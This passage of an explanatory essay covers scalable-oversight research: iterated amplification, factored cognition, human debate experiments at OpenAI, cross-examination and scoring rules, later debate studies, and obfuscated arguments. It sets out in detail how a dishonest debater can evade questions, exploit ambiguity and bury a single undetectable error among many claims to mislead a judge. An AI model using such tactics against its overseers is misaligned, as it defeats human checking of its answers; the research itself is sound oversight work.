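A reader called cousin_it objected in a comment on the essay that many machines might satisfy the definition, some of them weird. For example, if Hugh always repeats whatever the machine tells him, any answer satisfies the definition. A tree of limited depth avoids this problem because the people at the bottom have to answer unaided. Christiano was also unsure how capable a real version would be. It could not be more capable than the learning method used to build it, and he guessed that a version trained by imitation would fall short of that limit. A more cautious Hugh would make the system more likely to reflect his interests but also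 less capable.

HCH is useful only if people can divide up difficult thinking in this way. The factored cognition hypothesis is that hard questions can be answered by breaking them into many small steps, each of which a person can understand. Christiano and colleagues gave several reasons for optimism. Organisations often do much better than individuals, and copies of a model have no office politics or conflicting interests. The copies can work one after another if the task does not divide into parallel parts. Even a very inefficient division can help. If ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one, the single model still has something to learn from them.

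The research nonprofit Ought was already studying whether people could answer difficult questions if each person handled a small piece without knowing the larger context (Ought, 2018). In one of its later experiments, each participant saw a single step of an argument about a film review and judged whether it was valid. This exposed some of the bad arguments, but participants disagreed so much that Ought considered the method brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps.

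*Solving math problems by relay* describes a related experiment in which programmers took short turns at mathematical puzzles and built on earlier players' work. One puzzle needed a fast test for prime numbers, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. The players solved Prize Strings, but seven of them worked on another puzzle, Empty Chairs, without finishing it. The relay was a chain of people rather than a tree, and far smaller than anything HCH assumes, so its failures are weak evidence about what a large tree could do.

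EleutherAI, an open research group, tested factored cognition on a language model. The model made more mistakes on problems that required more levels of steps. The group pointed out that the final answer is valid only if every step is right. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only about 37 per cent of the time. A system that divides its work this way therefore needs a way to catch errors.

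### How amplification compares with debate

Irving and colleagues called debate and amplification approximately equivalent. Their argument starts from two definitions of PSPACE, the class of problems that ideal debaters can settle before a limited judge. One uses adversarial games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate. The other uses recursion of polynomial depth, where a procedure calls itself on smaller questions, as in amplification.

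Amplification and debate both deal with a large tree of smaller questions. Amplification combines answers from every branch, so a false answer anywhere can spoil the result, whereas a debate follows a single path. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) likewise describes splitting up tasks as a breadth-first search and debate as a depth-first one.

Amplification requires more of people than debate does, because they have to teach the system how to split questions and combine the answers, whereas in debate they only judge. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that people would probably need a fair amount of training to split questions completely and reliably, and he had little confidence that they could learn to. In the résumé example, people who have never considered that they might be biased will not ask whether the applicant's name affected their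 decision, but a debater could raise it. Irving also found that amplification tended to push people towards abstract questions. Someone choosing a holiday might have to start by asking what would be a good way to choose one, while a debater can just propose Bali.

Debate can also be shorter than amplification. In amplification, a person splits a question into perhaps two to ten parts, but a debater can reply with any statement. To find the best of 1,000 destinations by comparing them in pairs, an amplification tree needs about ten levels. In a debate, one player names a destination and the other names a better one. The shorter length depends on very capable debaters. If a single black swan exists and the opponent cannot find it, the claim that there are none will win.

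An advantage of amplification over debate is that an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, so no copy has a reason to stand by an earlier mistake, as a debater does. The simplest form of amplification also trains by imitation, so it does not reward persuasion. Neither Irving nor Christiano wanted to rely heavily on that difference, and Christiano expected practical versions to add reinforcement learning, because exactly imitating an expert is usually harder than doing the expert's task. He thought the main benefit of debate was in choosing what to train on. An error deep in an amplification tree might never come up in training, but a debater would gain by steering the debate towards it.

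Irving and colleagues suggested ways to bring amplification and debate closer together. Developers could train the part of an amplification system that asks subquestions by rewarding it when it exposes inconsistencies in the answers, which would make it resemble a debater. They could also train debaters partly on statements written by people.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In March 2018, before the group had published its experiments, MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the plan in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He argued that a system made of well-intentioned parts need not be well-intentioned itself. Christiano had described to him a large organisation of people who each live for one day and pass questions to one another, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought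 experiment in which someone who speaks no Chinese sits in a room and produces Chinese replies by following written rules. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside cannot use that understanding to order a favourite dish.

Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that is hard to explain to anyone without a real grasp of calculus. He imagined workers who each start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of it. He did not see how they could invent the technique unless they were carrying out a larger program they did not understand. In that case their good intentions would not help, because they could not tell whether the program was using the technique for good or for harm.

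Christiano, whose replies appear alongside Yudkowsky's text, agreed that well-intentioned workers can carry out a harmful process. But he thought misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization, in which something inside the system pursues a goal nobody intended. He hoped to start with weak agents free of such optimization, combine them in ways that added ability without introducing it, and repeat. He thought he and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether difficult thinking can be divided up, and he proposed finding simple tasks on which they expected different results. The 2018 experiments did not test this disagreement, because a programmer who understood the entire method had written it into the script.

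Yudkowsky's second objection was to the imitation itself. He found it exciting that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, but making such a copy takes more ability than the original has. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator, yet cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. A system able to copy people that well might already be dangerously powerful, and developers would first have to align it by some other method. A less exact copy might differ from the person in ways that no judge would notice.

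Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his plan did not depend on it. He wanted the amplified system to inspect the weaker model during training, with access to its internal workings, and he wanted to use other techniques to prevent rare but disastrous failures. He wrote that if either turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a version in which the amplified system makes such an inspection each time the model's training target changes.

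The objection about the whole and its parts is more serious for the method, because better inspection of a single model would not resolve it. It resembles the team's later problem with obfuscated arguments. That problem also affects amplification, because a person can combine subanswers that all look sound and reach a false conclusion. Yudkowsky still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

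### What became of the method

According to Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), alignment researchers around 2018 discussed iterated amplification far more than any other proposal for scalable oversight. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, broadly agrees with Yudkowsky that amplification hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between copies of the model. He adds that the team's engineering work soon diverged from the theory. Christiano's case for amplification relied on imitation being safe, but the language-model projects used RLHF because it gave better results. The team returned to splitting up tasks in 2021, however, when it trained models to summarize whole books.

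Later research on oversight has mostly tested debate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) lists amplification among the proposed methods, but the four earlier sets of experiments it reviews all concern debate. A likely reason, given in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025), is that people's ability to split up tasks is hard to scale to complex work. The paper proposes training models to do the splitting while people stay involved.

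Models now routinely split up tasks. *Hermes* (2026) prompts a model to delegate one to three tasks to other copies, called subagents, and to include all the context each task needs. The model may divide the problem, have several subagents each solve the whole problem independently, or ask them to check a proposed answer. This is close to the division of labour that Christiano and colleagues described, but a model, not a person, decides how to split the problem, so the person's judgement no longer defines what counts as a good answer.

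The name is also still used in commercial training. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced open language models trained by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", another name for the method. Here amplification means giving the model more computation, for example to reason at length, check its answers or try several. The model then learns to produce the improved answer directly, and the cycle repeats. The company reported that its model with 70 billion parameters beat Meta's newer Llama 4 model with 109 billion, and *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the approach to a model with 671 billion. These results support the idea that a model can learn from a slower, more careful version of itself, but they do not test oversight, because no person splits the questions or combines the answers.

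*DxHF* (2025) tested a much smaller step, an interface that breaks complex texts into individual claims for people who are comparing them to provide training feedback. In a crowdsourced study, this made their feedback significantly more accurate, particularly when they might otherwise have been unsure which text was better. The interface splits each text only once, and no model learns to answer harder questions from the result.

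## Debates between human experts

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued for testing debate with people instead of AI systems. The method resembles the Wizard of Oz technique used by designers of computer interfaces, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine, except that nobody would be hidden. They announced that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists for it, since most AI safety researchers had no training in experiments on people.

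The researchers wanted each experiment to test whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest. Counting wins is not enough to show this, because many people are reluctant or clumsy liars, and an honest debater who beats them might still lose to an AI system that had practised. The experimenters must also know the right answer to the task, and a wrong answer must look plausible to the judge. A full proof must be too long to write out, since otherwise a debate would be unnecessary. The judge also needs something to check, which rules out a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw. Finally, the honest side should not win because of human weaknesses that an AI system would not share, such as the trouble liars had inventing details quickly in OpenAI's game with cat and dog photographs.

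Staff at OpenAI had already held a few informal debates about theoretical computer science. In one, the judge, a layperson, misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding because the judge had said so little. In the next debate, which was about how fast a quantum computer could solve Boolean satisfiability, the judges could ask questions throughout. Boolean satisfiability is the problem of finding inputs that make a logical circuit output "true". The liar claimed to have a fast algorithm, while the honest debater argued, as both experts believed, that the time probably grows exponentially. Each could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and the honest debater used the quote to show that the liar's algorithm broke a basic rule about quantum probabilities. All the judges picked the honest debater, though Irving and Askell offered the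 debate as an illustration, not as data.

The researchers thought experiments with human debaters were more likely to show that one set of debate rules was better than another than to show that any set was reliable, because accuracy on a simple task might not carry over to advanced AI. They also expected failures to be more trustworthy evidence than successes, because if alignment gets harder as systems become more capable, rules that fail with people will probably fail with those systems too.

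### From crowd workers to physics puzzles

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues began running debates in which an honest debater defended the correct answer and a dishonest debater defended a worse one. At first the two took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The researchers planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline was their accuracy before reading anything, and the harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation for either the right or the wrong answer.

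Screening the workers did not fully stop them from rushing. The researchers then switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them, so careless judging was not the whole explanation. When the honest debater steered towards the flaw in an argument, the dishonest debater often managed to change the subject.

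The researchers dropped the baselines and set an absolute target. Judges should pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide, and everyone involved should feel that dishonesty is a handicap. Detecting a small difference from a baseline takes many judgements, so the researchers could check the new target much faster and revise the rules more often.

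The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but a firm grasp of the concepts. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level will fall, stay the same or rise when the ice melts. It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the melted ice fills exactly that space. The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read. They preferred physics questions because the judge lacks the concepts as well as the facts, and they thought any useful method would have to cope with that.

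Good questions were hard to find. A puzzle about a slinky failed because videos clearly showed what the toy did, but none of the debaters could explain why. Other questions had a second answer that could reasonably be defended. The team later appointed a "question-definer", who knew no more physics than the judge and decided what a question meant without seeing the debate.

By the end of 2019, the researchers were working mostly among themselves. They ran debates, looked for ways the dishonest debater could win, wrote a rule to prevent them, and started again. Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this work.

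### Evasion and misleading framing

The first problem was that dishonest debaters could evade questions. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added an unrelated question. A more careful reader would not necessarily have done better, because when two physicists each accuse the other of a mistake, a layperson cannot know which accusation to pursue.

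The researchers replaced free text with structured rounds:

1. Each debater supports a position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater may object to the other's claims or to the way they fit together.
3. The other debater either accepts an objection or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objection is left, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides the final disagreement. Whoever wins it wins the debate.

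The judge had to assume that at least one debater never lied or misled. Anything both debaters accepted therefore counted as true, and a debater caught in one lie lost. This assumption was meant to spare judges the harder job of weighing two complete arguments against each other.

A dishonest debater could also mislead the judge with only true claims, by breaking the problem down in the wrong way. If the honest debater only attacked those claims, the judge kept thinking about the question in the dishonest debater's terms. The researchers therefore had both debaters write their own arguments at the same time, before either attacked. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had added a "meta-debate" question to every round (*Debate update*): given everything claimed in this round, which answer is better? The honest debater can make that question the subject of the next round and explain why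 the true claims do not support the conclusion.

The debaters also stopped arguing about whether claims were true, because some claims, such as "The king of France is bald" when France has no king, are hard to call true or false. Instead, the judge chose the better of two answers to a question. An expert who was unsure could then win by saying so, if the opponent had been overconfident.

### Ambiguity and cross-examination

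Short claims created another problem because they are often ambiguous. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10: three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the second range includes 5, the debater has counted 5 twice. If it does not, the range contains only one prime, 7. The debater can say the range includes 5 when the opponent disputes the count of two, and that it excludes 5 when the opponent objects to the double counting.

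Debaters could ask what an ambiguous word such as "between" meant, but physics debates often had too little space to settle every meaning. One debate concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, and the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water, but the air had also been taking up room below the surface, and the total displacement does not change. The tub would overflow only if the displacement of the ice and air together increased. Whichever step the honest debater challenged, the dishonest one could choose the meaning of "displacement" that made that step true. Explaining this switch to the judge sometimes worked, but not reliably.

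Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, which was impossible because there were too many ways a debate could go. Chelsea Voss, a colleague at OpenAI, suggested what became cross-examination, a rule that lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent that does not know how the debate went on. With AI systems this is easy, since a program can save a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air:

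| The copy's answer | What the honest debater attacks | Why the argument fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | The step from greater displacement to an overflow | The ice can push aside more water while the total stays the same |
| The ice and the air | The claim that the iceberg sinks lower | The air escapes instead of sinking |
| No clear answer, or a different one each time | The dishonest debater's honesty | The judge can see the evasion or contradiction |

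The copy does not know which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot pick whichever meaning is convenient. The honest debater may ask roughly ten times and show the judge only the most useful answer. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time until someone quotes it.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debaters needed a substitute. In one version, a debater surprised by an answer could return to the round where the opponent first used the disputed words and replay the debate from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. In another version, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered in the opponent's place, which gave debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they meant.

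### From PSPACE to NEXP

With ideal debaters, the original game can settle any problem in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues showed that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Both the solution and the steps needed to check it may be far too long for anyone to read.

Suppose a dishonest debater gives the wrong result for a very long computation. In the original game, the debaters find the faulty step by repeated halving, as with the count of primes, and the dishonest debater has to say what was in the computer's memory at each halfway point. This works only if the contents of the memory are short enough to write down. If they are longer than the judge can read, the dishonest debater can describe the halfway point only vaguely. Each half of the computation fits some version of the missing details, but no version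 fits both halves. The debater can then choose the details to suit whichever half the opponent challenges, as with the two meanings of "the iceberg".

With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater, saved at the start, for any single bit of the memory at any step. The copy's answers cannot depend on what happened later in the debate, so together they form a complete record of the computation, fixed in advance but never written out. Since the record leads to a wrong result, it must contain an error. The honest debater can find it by repeatedly splitting the computation until one step remains, which involves only a few bits that the judge can check. If the dishonest debater then changes one of those bits, the honest debater quotes the copy's answer. If the copy answers at random, asking it the same question several times exposes a contradiction.

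The argument assumes that the honest debater can predict what the copy will say. Barnes and colleagues justified this assumption by making both debaters copies of one model. Like the PSPACE result, the argument also assumes unlimited computing power. After the team encountered obfuscated arguments, it gave up hope that real debaters could come close to this.

Cross-examination could also make training unstable. A dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, but it has to stay consistent with its own earlier copies, and the opponent is another copy of the same model. The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but cannot secretly agree on it. They suspected that such a game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides chose, at least one side would want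 to change.

### Payments and probabilities

Someone also has to choose which disagreement to pursue. The debaters know more than the judge about where the mistake is, but only the honest one wants to find it. When the researchers let a randomly picked debater choose, the dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could decide. The team worried about endless draws as much as about dishonest wins, because a method that keeps ending in draws is useless.

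Their solution was to make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can do this several times and regain the points by winning, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument gives up points and finds no flaw. If both offer points, the program picks one debater at random, and if neither does, the debate ends.

Uncertain claims needed a different kind of score. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim its true probability, 98 per cent, and the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. The claim turns out to be true 98 times in 100, and each time the exaggerated answer looks slightly better. Debaters trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a proper scoring rule, under which a debater expects the highest score by stating the true probability, and told debaters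 to maximise their expected score. With a logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater's lead on each claim is

ln(0.9999 / 0.98) ≈ 0.02 if the claim is true

ln(0.0001 / 0.02) ≈ −5.3 if it is false

Over 100 such claims, the exaggeration gains about 2 points on the 98 true ones and loses about 10.6 on the 2 false ones.

Sometimes the honest debater knew that two claims could not both be true but did not know which was false. Giving each claim a 50 per cent chance would not show that they conflicted, so the rules allowed conditional answers, such as 50 per cent for the first claim and zero for the second if the first is true.

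### What the experiments can support

Neither write-up reports how often judges were right under any version of the rules. The researchers used a small set of questions whose answers they knew, and in at least one debate Barnes played both sides. This is a reasonable way to look for flaws in the rules, since one trick that reliably beats an honest expert is enough to show that they are inadequate, but it cannot show that the rules work. The researchers based their statement that cross-examination seemed to help in practice on their impressions of a few examples.

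The team also screened its judges. Workers recruited through Positly, a website that finds participants for studies, gave poor judgements, apparently because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. The team then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Irving and Askell had already defended this kind of selection, arguing that an AI developer can choose and train its judges. But results from such judges are weak evidence of how people in general would do.

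In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outsiders to play the dishonest side. Barnes wanted people who knew physics, were very good at deception and believed that the rules could be beaten. They would face trained honest debaters, whom OpenAI offered $30 an hour, and judges would have five minutes to decide the final round. This tested the rules better than debates among the people who had written them. The December write-up gives no win rates, and by then the team had found arguments that its rules could not handle.

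### Later studies with human judges

Later researchers returned to baselines and hidden texts, both of which the OpenAI team had dropped. The earliest of these experiments, in 2022, found that short debates did not help judges answer questions about a story they could not read. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debating team. The debaters had read a science fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. The judge could question the debaters and chose when to stop, under the scoring rule

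score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talked to a single expert who argued for the right answer half of the time and the wrong one otherwise. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and such oversights should become rarer with practice. In consultancies, 52 per cent of the mistakes came from an expert obscuring the evidence, and these mistakes should become more common as experts gain practice. When GPT-4 took the experts' place, debate had no advantage. The researchers introduced consultancy only partway through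 the study, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled.

Akbir Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), used language models as the debaters on a similar task, with both people and models as judges. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, reported that human judges were again more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning, as predicted in the 2018 proposal. But a hidden story is easier to judge than unfamiliar physics, because a judge who sees the right quotation can usually understand it. Michael noted that researchers at DeepMind got no positive results with model judges on other kinds of questions, where the debaters had no hidden text.

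Two more recent studies tested people's judgement of facts about the world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed factual claims, including some about COVID-19. The judges were right 70.1 per cent of the time after a debate, more often than with a consultant. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues gave 507 people claims about ten scientific and technological topics, and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, using at most 100 words a turn. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, but went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after a consultancy.

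That is a real improvement, but 57.6 per cent is still close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. Combining several judges' answers by weighted voting raised the figure to 65.3 per cent. Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one claim helped people judge a related claim. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it only weakly supports their conclusion that the benefit transfers.

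None of these accuracies reaches the 90 per cent that the OpenAI team had demanded, and researchers disagree about what such experiments should measure. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for alignment, and proposes one based on the agents' scores. Barnes defended the old standard the same year in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). She argued that experimenters who want only a statistically significant gain over a baseline need many debates, so each has to be cheap and shallow. She preferred to test whether well-trained judges who engage deeply with the subject get the right answer "with very high reliability".

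Barnes's standard suits the way debate would train an AI system. An average of 84 per cent means that most of the lies those particular debaters told failed, but an AI system in training would search for the lies that work and repeat them. Barnes and colleagues had written that for honesty to be the best strategy, it must beat every dishonest strategy more than half the time. A good average against unpractised liars does not establish that. The standard's drawback is that, without published accuracy figures, nobody outside the team could check how close the team's rules came to 90 per cent, whereas other researchers could repeat the comparison with consultancy, and did.

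Irving agreed with Barnes that the OpenAI experiments had met a higher standard than some later ones. He added that most experiments since then had been too small or too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

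## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

By late 2020, the debate team had rules against evasion, misleading framing and ambiguity. That December, Barnes and Christiano described a dishonest strategy that worked despite all of these rules. The dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false answer, and the argument contains an error that ruins the conclusion but that neither debater can find. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

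An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument knows that its conclusion is false, and therefore that it contains a flaw. But when the judge asks where the flaw is, the honest debater can only answer that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater thinks is probably sound and the other thinks probably contains a mistake. Any step the judge checks will always be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct if it is obfuscated.

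### A number too large to factor

Barnes and Christiano's first example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but they don't reveal its factors, which are much harder to find. The debaters argue about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest debater runs such a primality test and proves it reliable in two steps, first that a certain lemma is true, and then that the lemma implies the test always recognises numbers that are not prime. The dishonest debater also gives two steps, claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor RSA-2048. If the debate continues, the dishonest debater splits each range into smaller ranges, almost all of which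 contain no factor.

The dishonest debater can also copy the honest debater's complaint and say that a step in the honest proof must be wrong, but that it is impossible to say which.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain to the judge that a mistake in a short proof about a primality test would be fairly easy to find, so failing to find one is good evidence for the proof. Failing to find a factor in an enormous range of numbers is hardly evidence at all, so judges could learn to reject arguments of that kind. Barnes and Christiano were concerned about obfuscated arguments without such a clear difference. They pointed out that people have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years.

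### One error among 1,024 claims

A construction in formal logic shows how a debater can spread the chance of error evenly over as many claims as needed. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks some statement A that, as far as anyone knows, is as likely to be true as false, and claims two things:

1. A
2. A ⇒ F

The arrow means "implies". In formal logic, an implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. If both claims were true, F would follow. Because F is false, exactly one of the claims is false. The first is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. Nobody knows which one is false, because nobody knows whether A is true.

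The debater defends each of these claims by splitting it again. To split a claim X, the debater picks a new fifty-fifty statement B and claims:

- B ⇒ X
- (B ⇒ X) ⇒ X

If X is true, both new claims are true. If X is false, exactly one is false: the first if B is true, and the second if B is false. A true claim therefore splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. After two rounds there are four claims. With B as the new statement for claim 1 and C for claim 2, the false one is:

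| If A is | and | the only false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims, and only one is false. A judge who checks 10 at random has just under a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Checking 100 raises the chance to 9.8 per cent, and the judge would have to check 512 for an even chance. An ordinary debate follows one path to one end claim, so only about one debate in a thousand reaches the false claim. Ten more rounds would bring the number of claims to over a million.

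Barnes and Christiano gave a looser recipe for arguments in ordinary language. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to help the case even if it is false. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends it in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has many useful falsehoods to build on.

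### The physics arguments

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could do this for every physics question they had been studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, each laid out as a tree. Each point in a tree is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. Below it are subquestions whose dishonest answers are together supposed to imply the dishonest answer above. At the early branches it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except by checking every point.

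The honest arguments were also long, and many of them depended on every step being right. One honest tree had about 30 points with less than half of it written out. The widest disagreement at the ends of its branches was between about 100 per cent and 96 per cent, so the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to favour the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask. In another tree, about icebergs, they had written more than 20 points and reached the end of only one branch. They thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one of the points as it stood.

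The researchers attributed the length of honest arguments to the difference between how an expert knows something and how a layperson can check it. An expert may answer a physics question quickly using concepts and intuitions from hundreds of other problems. The judge has none of these, so the debater must either justify them or argue without them. The resulting argument can be structured completely differently from the expert's own reasoning, and the expert may be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it.

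Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best moves in a debate might be impossible to compute. Barnes and Christiano added the observation that in ordinary debates between people, a dishonest debater could often create this situation on purpose and make it look like honest play. This suggested that the problem might come from a general dishonest strategy, not just from a few unlucky topics.

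The evidence for this problem is thin. It consists of a few examples from one field, and the people who built the arguments also judged how hard the flaws were to find. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find them, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically, and that people may not be naturally good at this strategy even if AI systems could use it. The team found similar tactics in debates with free text, but it was less clear how much they helped there, because a liar had so many other tricks available. One reader summarised the finding as saying that an expert can argue for a false claim in a way that an equally competent expert cannot fault, and reasonably asked whether this was peculiar to physics.

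### What limited debaters can establish

The PSPACE and NEXP results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. The team never expected to build such debaters, but had hoped that trained systems would have compact ways of thinking about huge arguments and could use them to lead the judge to the right part of the argument. Barnes and Christiano now considered this overly optimistic. They wrote that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a much more modest complexity class.

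MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, a wizard with unlimited powers, writes a proof of polynomial length. Arthur, a fast computer program that can use random numbers, checks the proof and must reach the right verdict with probability above two thirds. MA is much like NP with a randomised checker. For debate, this means someone must be able to write out the whole argument in terms the judge understands. An elaborate debate may then be unnecessary, since a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through every step.

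Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if they would find its flaws by looking in random places. This is possible if the argument is short enough, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. Debate could still help people with arguments too long to read, but only if those arguments were small compared with the computation used in training. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither short nor robust. They were already looking at ways to check what a model has learned from data, which became the team's next proposal.

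Amplification has the same problem, even though it has no dishonest debater. Suppose a person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime, splits the numbers below it into a thousand ranges, and asks a copy of the model whether each range contains a factor. The model does not know, so it answers "no", which is nearly always right. The person combines a thousand reasonable-looking answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. The counterpart of an obfuscated argument is therefore a split that includes subquestions the model cannot answer. A wrong answer reached this way can look just like a right answer reached by a good split, unless someone works through the entire tree of subquestions.

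### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accepted that the debaters must be able to write out the full argument, and worked out how little of it a person has to check. Debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs far less. They modelled human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers one question at a time. The debaters predict what people would say, so only the judge's questions need human answers.

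*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a later post about this work, describes the simplest version in three steps:

1. Alice carries out the task and writes down every step, including a prediction of the human answer wherever the task calls for judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that is supposedly wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, with at most one question to a person. Alice wins if the step is right and Bob wins if it is wrong.

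If the task takes T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T log T steps to win. The number of questions people must answer stays constant as T grows. An obfuscated argument does not work here, because Alice has to write out every step in a form that Bob can check.

People often disagree, so in a second version Alice predicts probabilities. In one example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

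Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long task. The theorem for this version assumes that if every predicted probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the final result is off by at most Kδ, for some number K. The honest side then wins with a probability of at least 60 per cent, which repeated debates can raise, and the number of human questions grows with K². For a task of a million steps, the protocol saves human effort only if K is well below 1,000. If errors build up at every step, K can be as large as the number of steps, and the protocol saves no human effort. The researchers also checked a version of the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

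With this assumption, the protocol covers problems in MA where the proof may also appeal to human judgement. It greatly reduces the work of checking, but the limit that Barnes and Christiano described remains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed the need for a complete, human-checkable argument among their open problems. They also noted that the theory assumes that debaters can predict human judgements very accurately and that those judgements are sound.

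The complete argument may be far too long. If an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, using shortcuts it has learned, and each step would take 1,000 smaller steps to justify to a person, the whole argument has a million steps. Alice could write only the first 1,000 and then expand one that Bob chooses, for a total of 2,000, but Bob would have to know which of the first 1,000 is wrong. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that Alice can fill those steps with claims that neither debater can check, so again neither can find the flaw.
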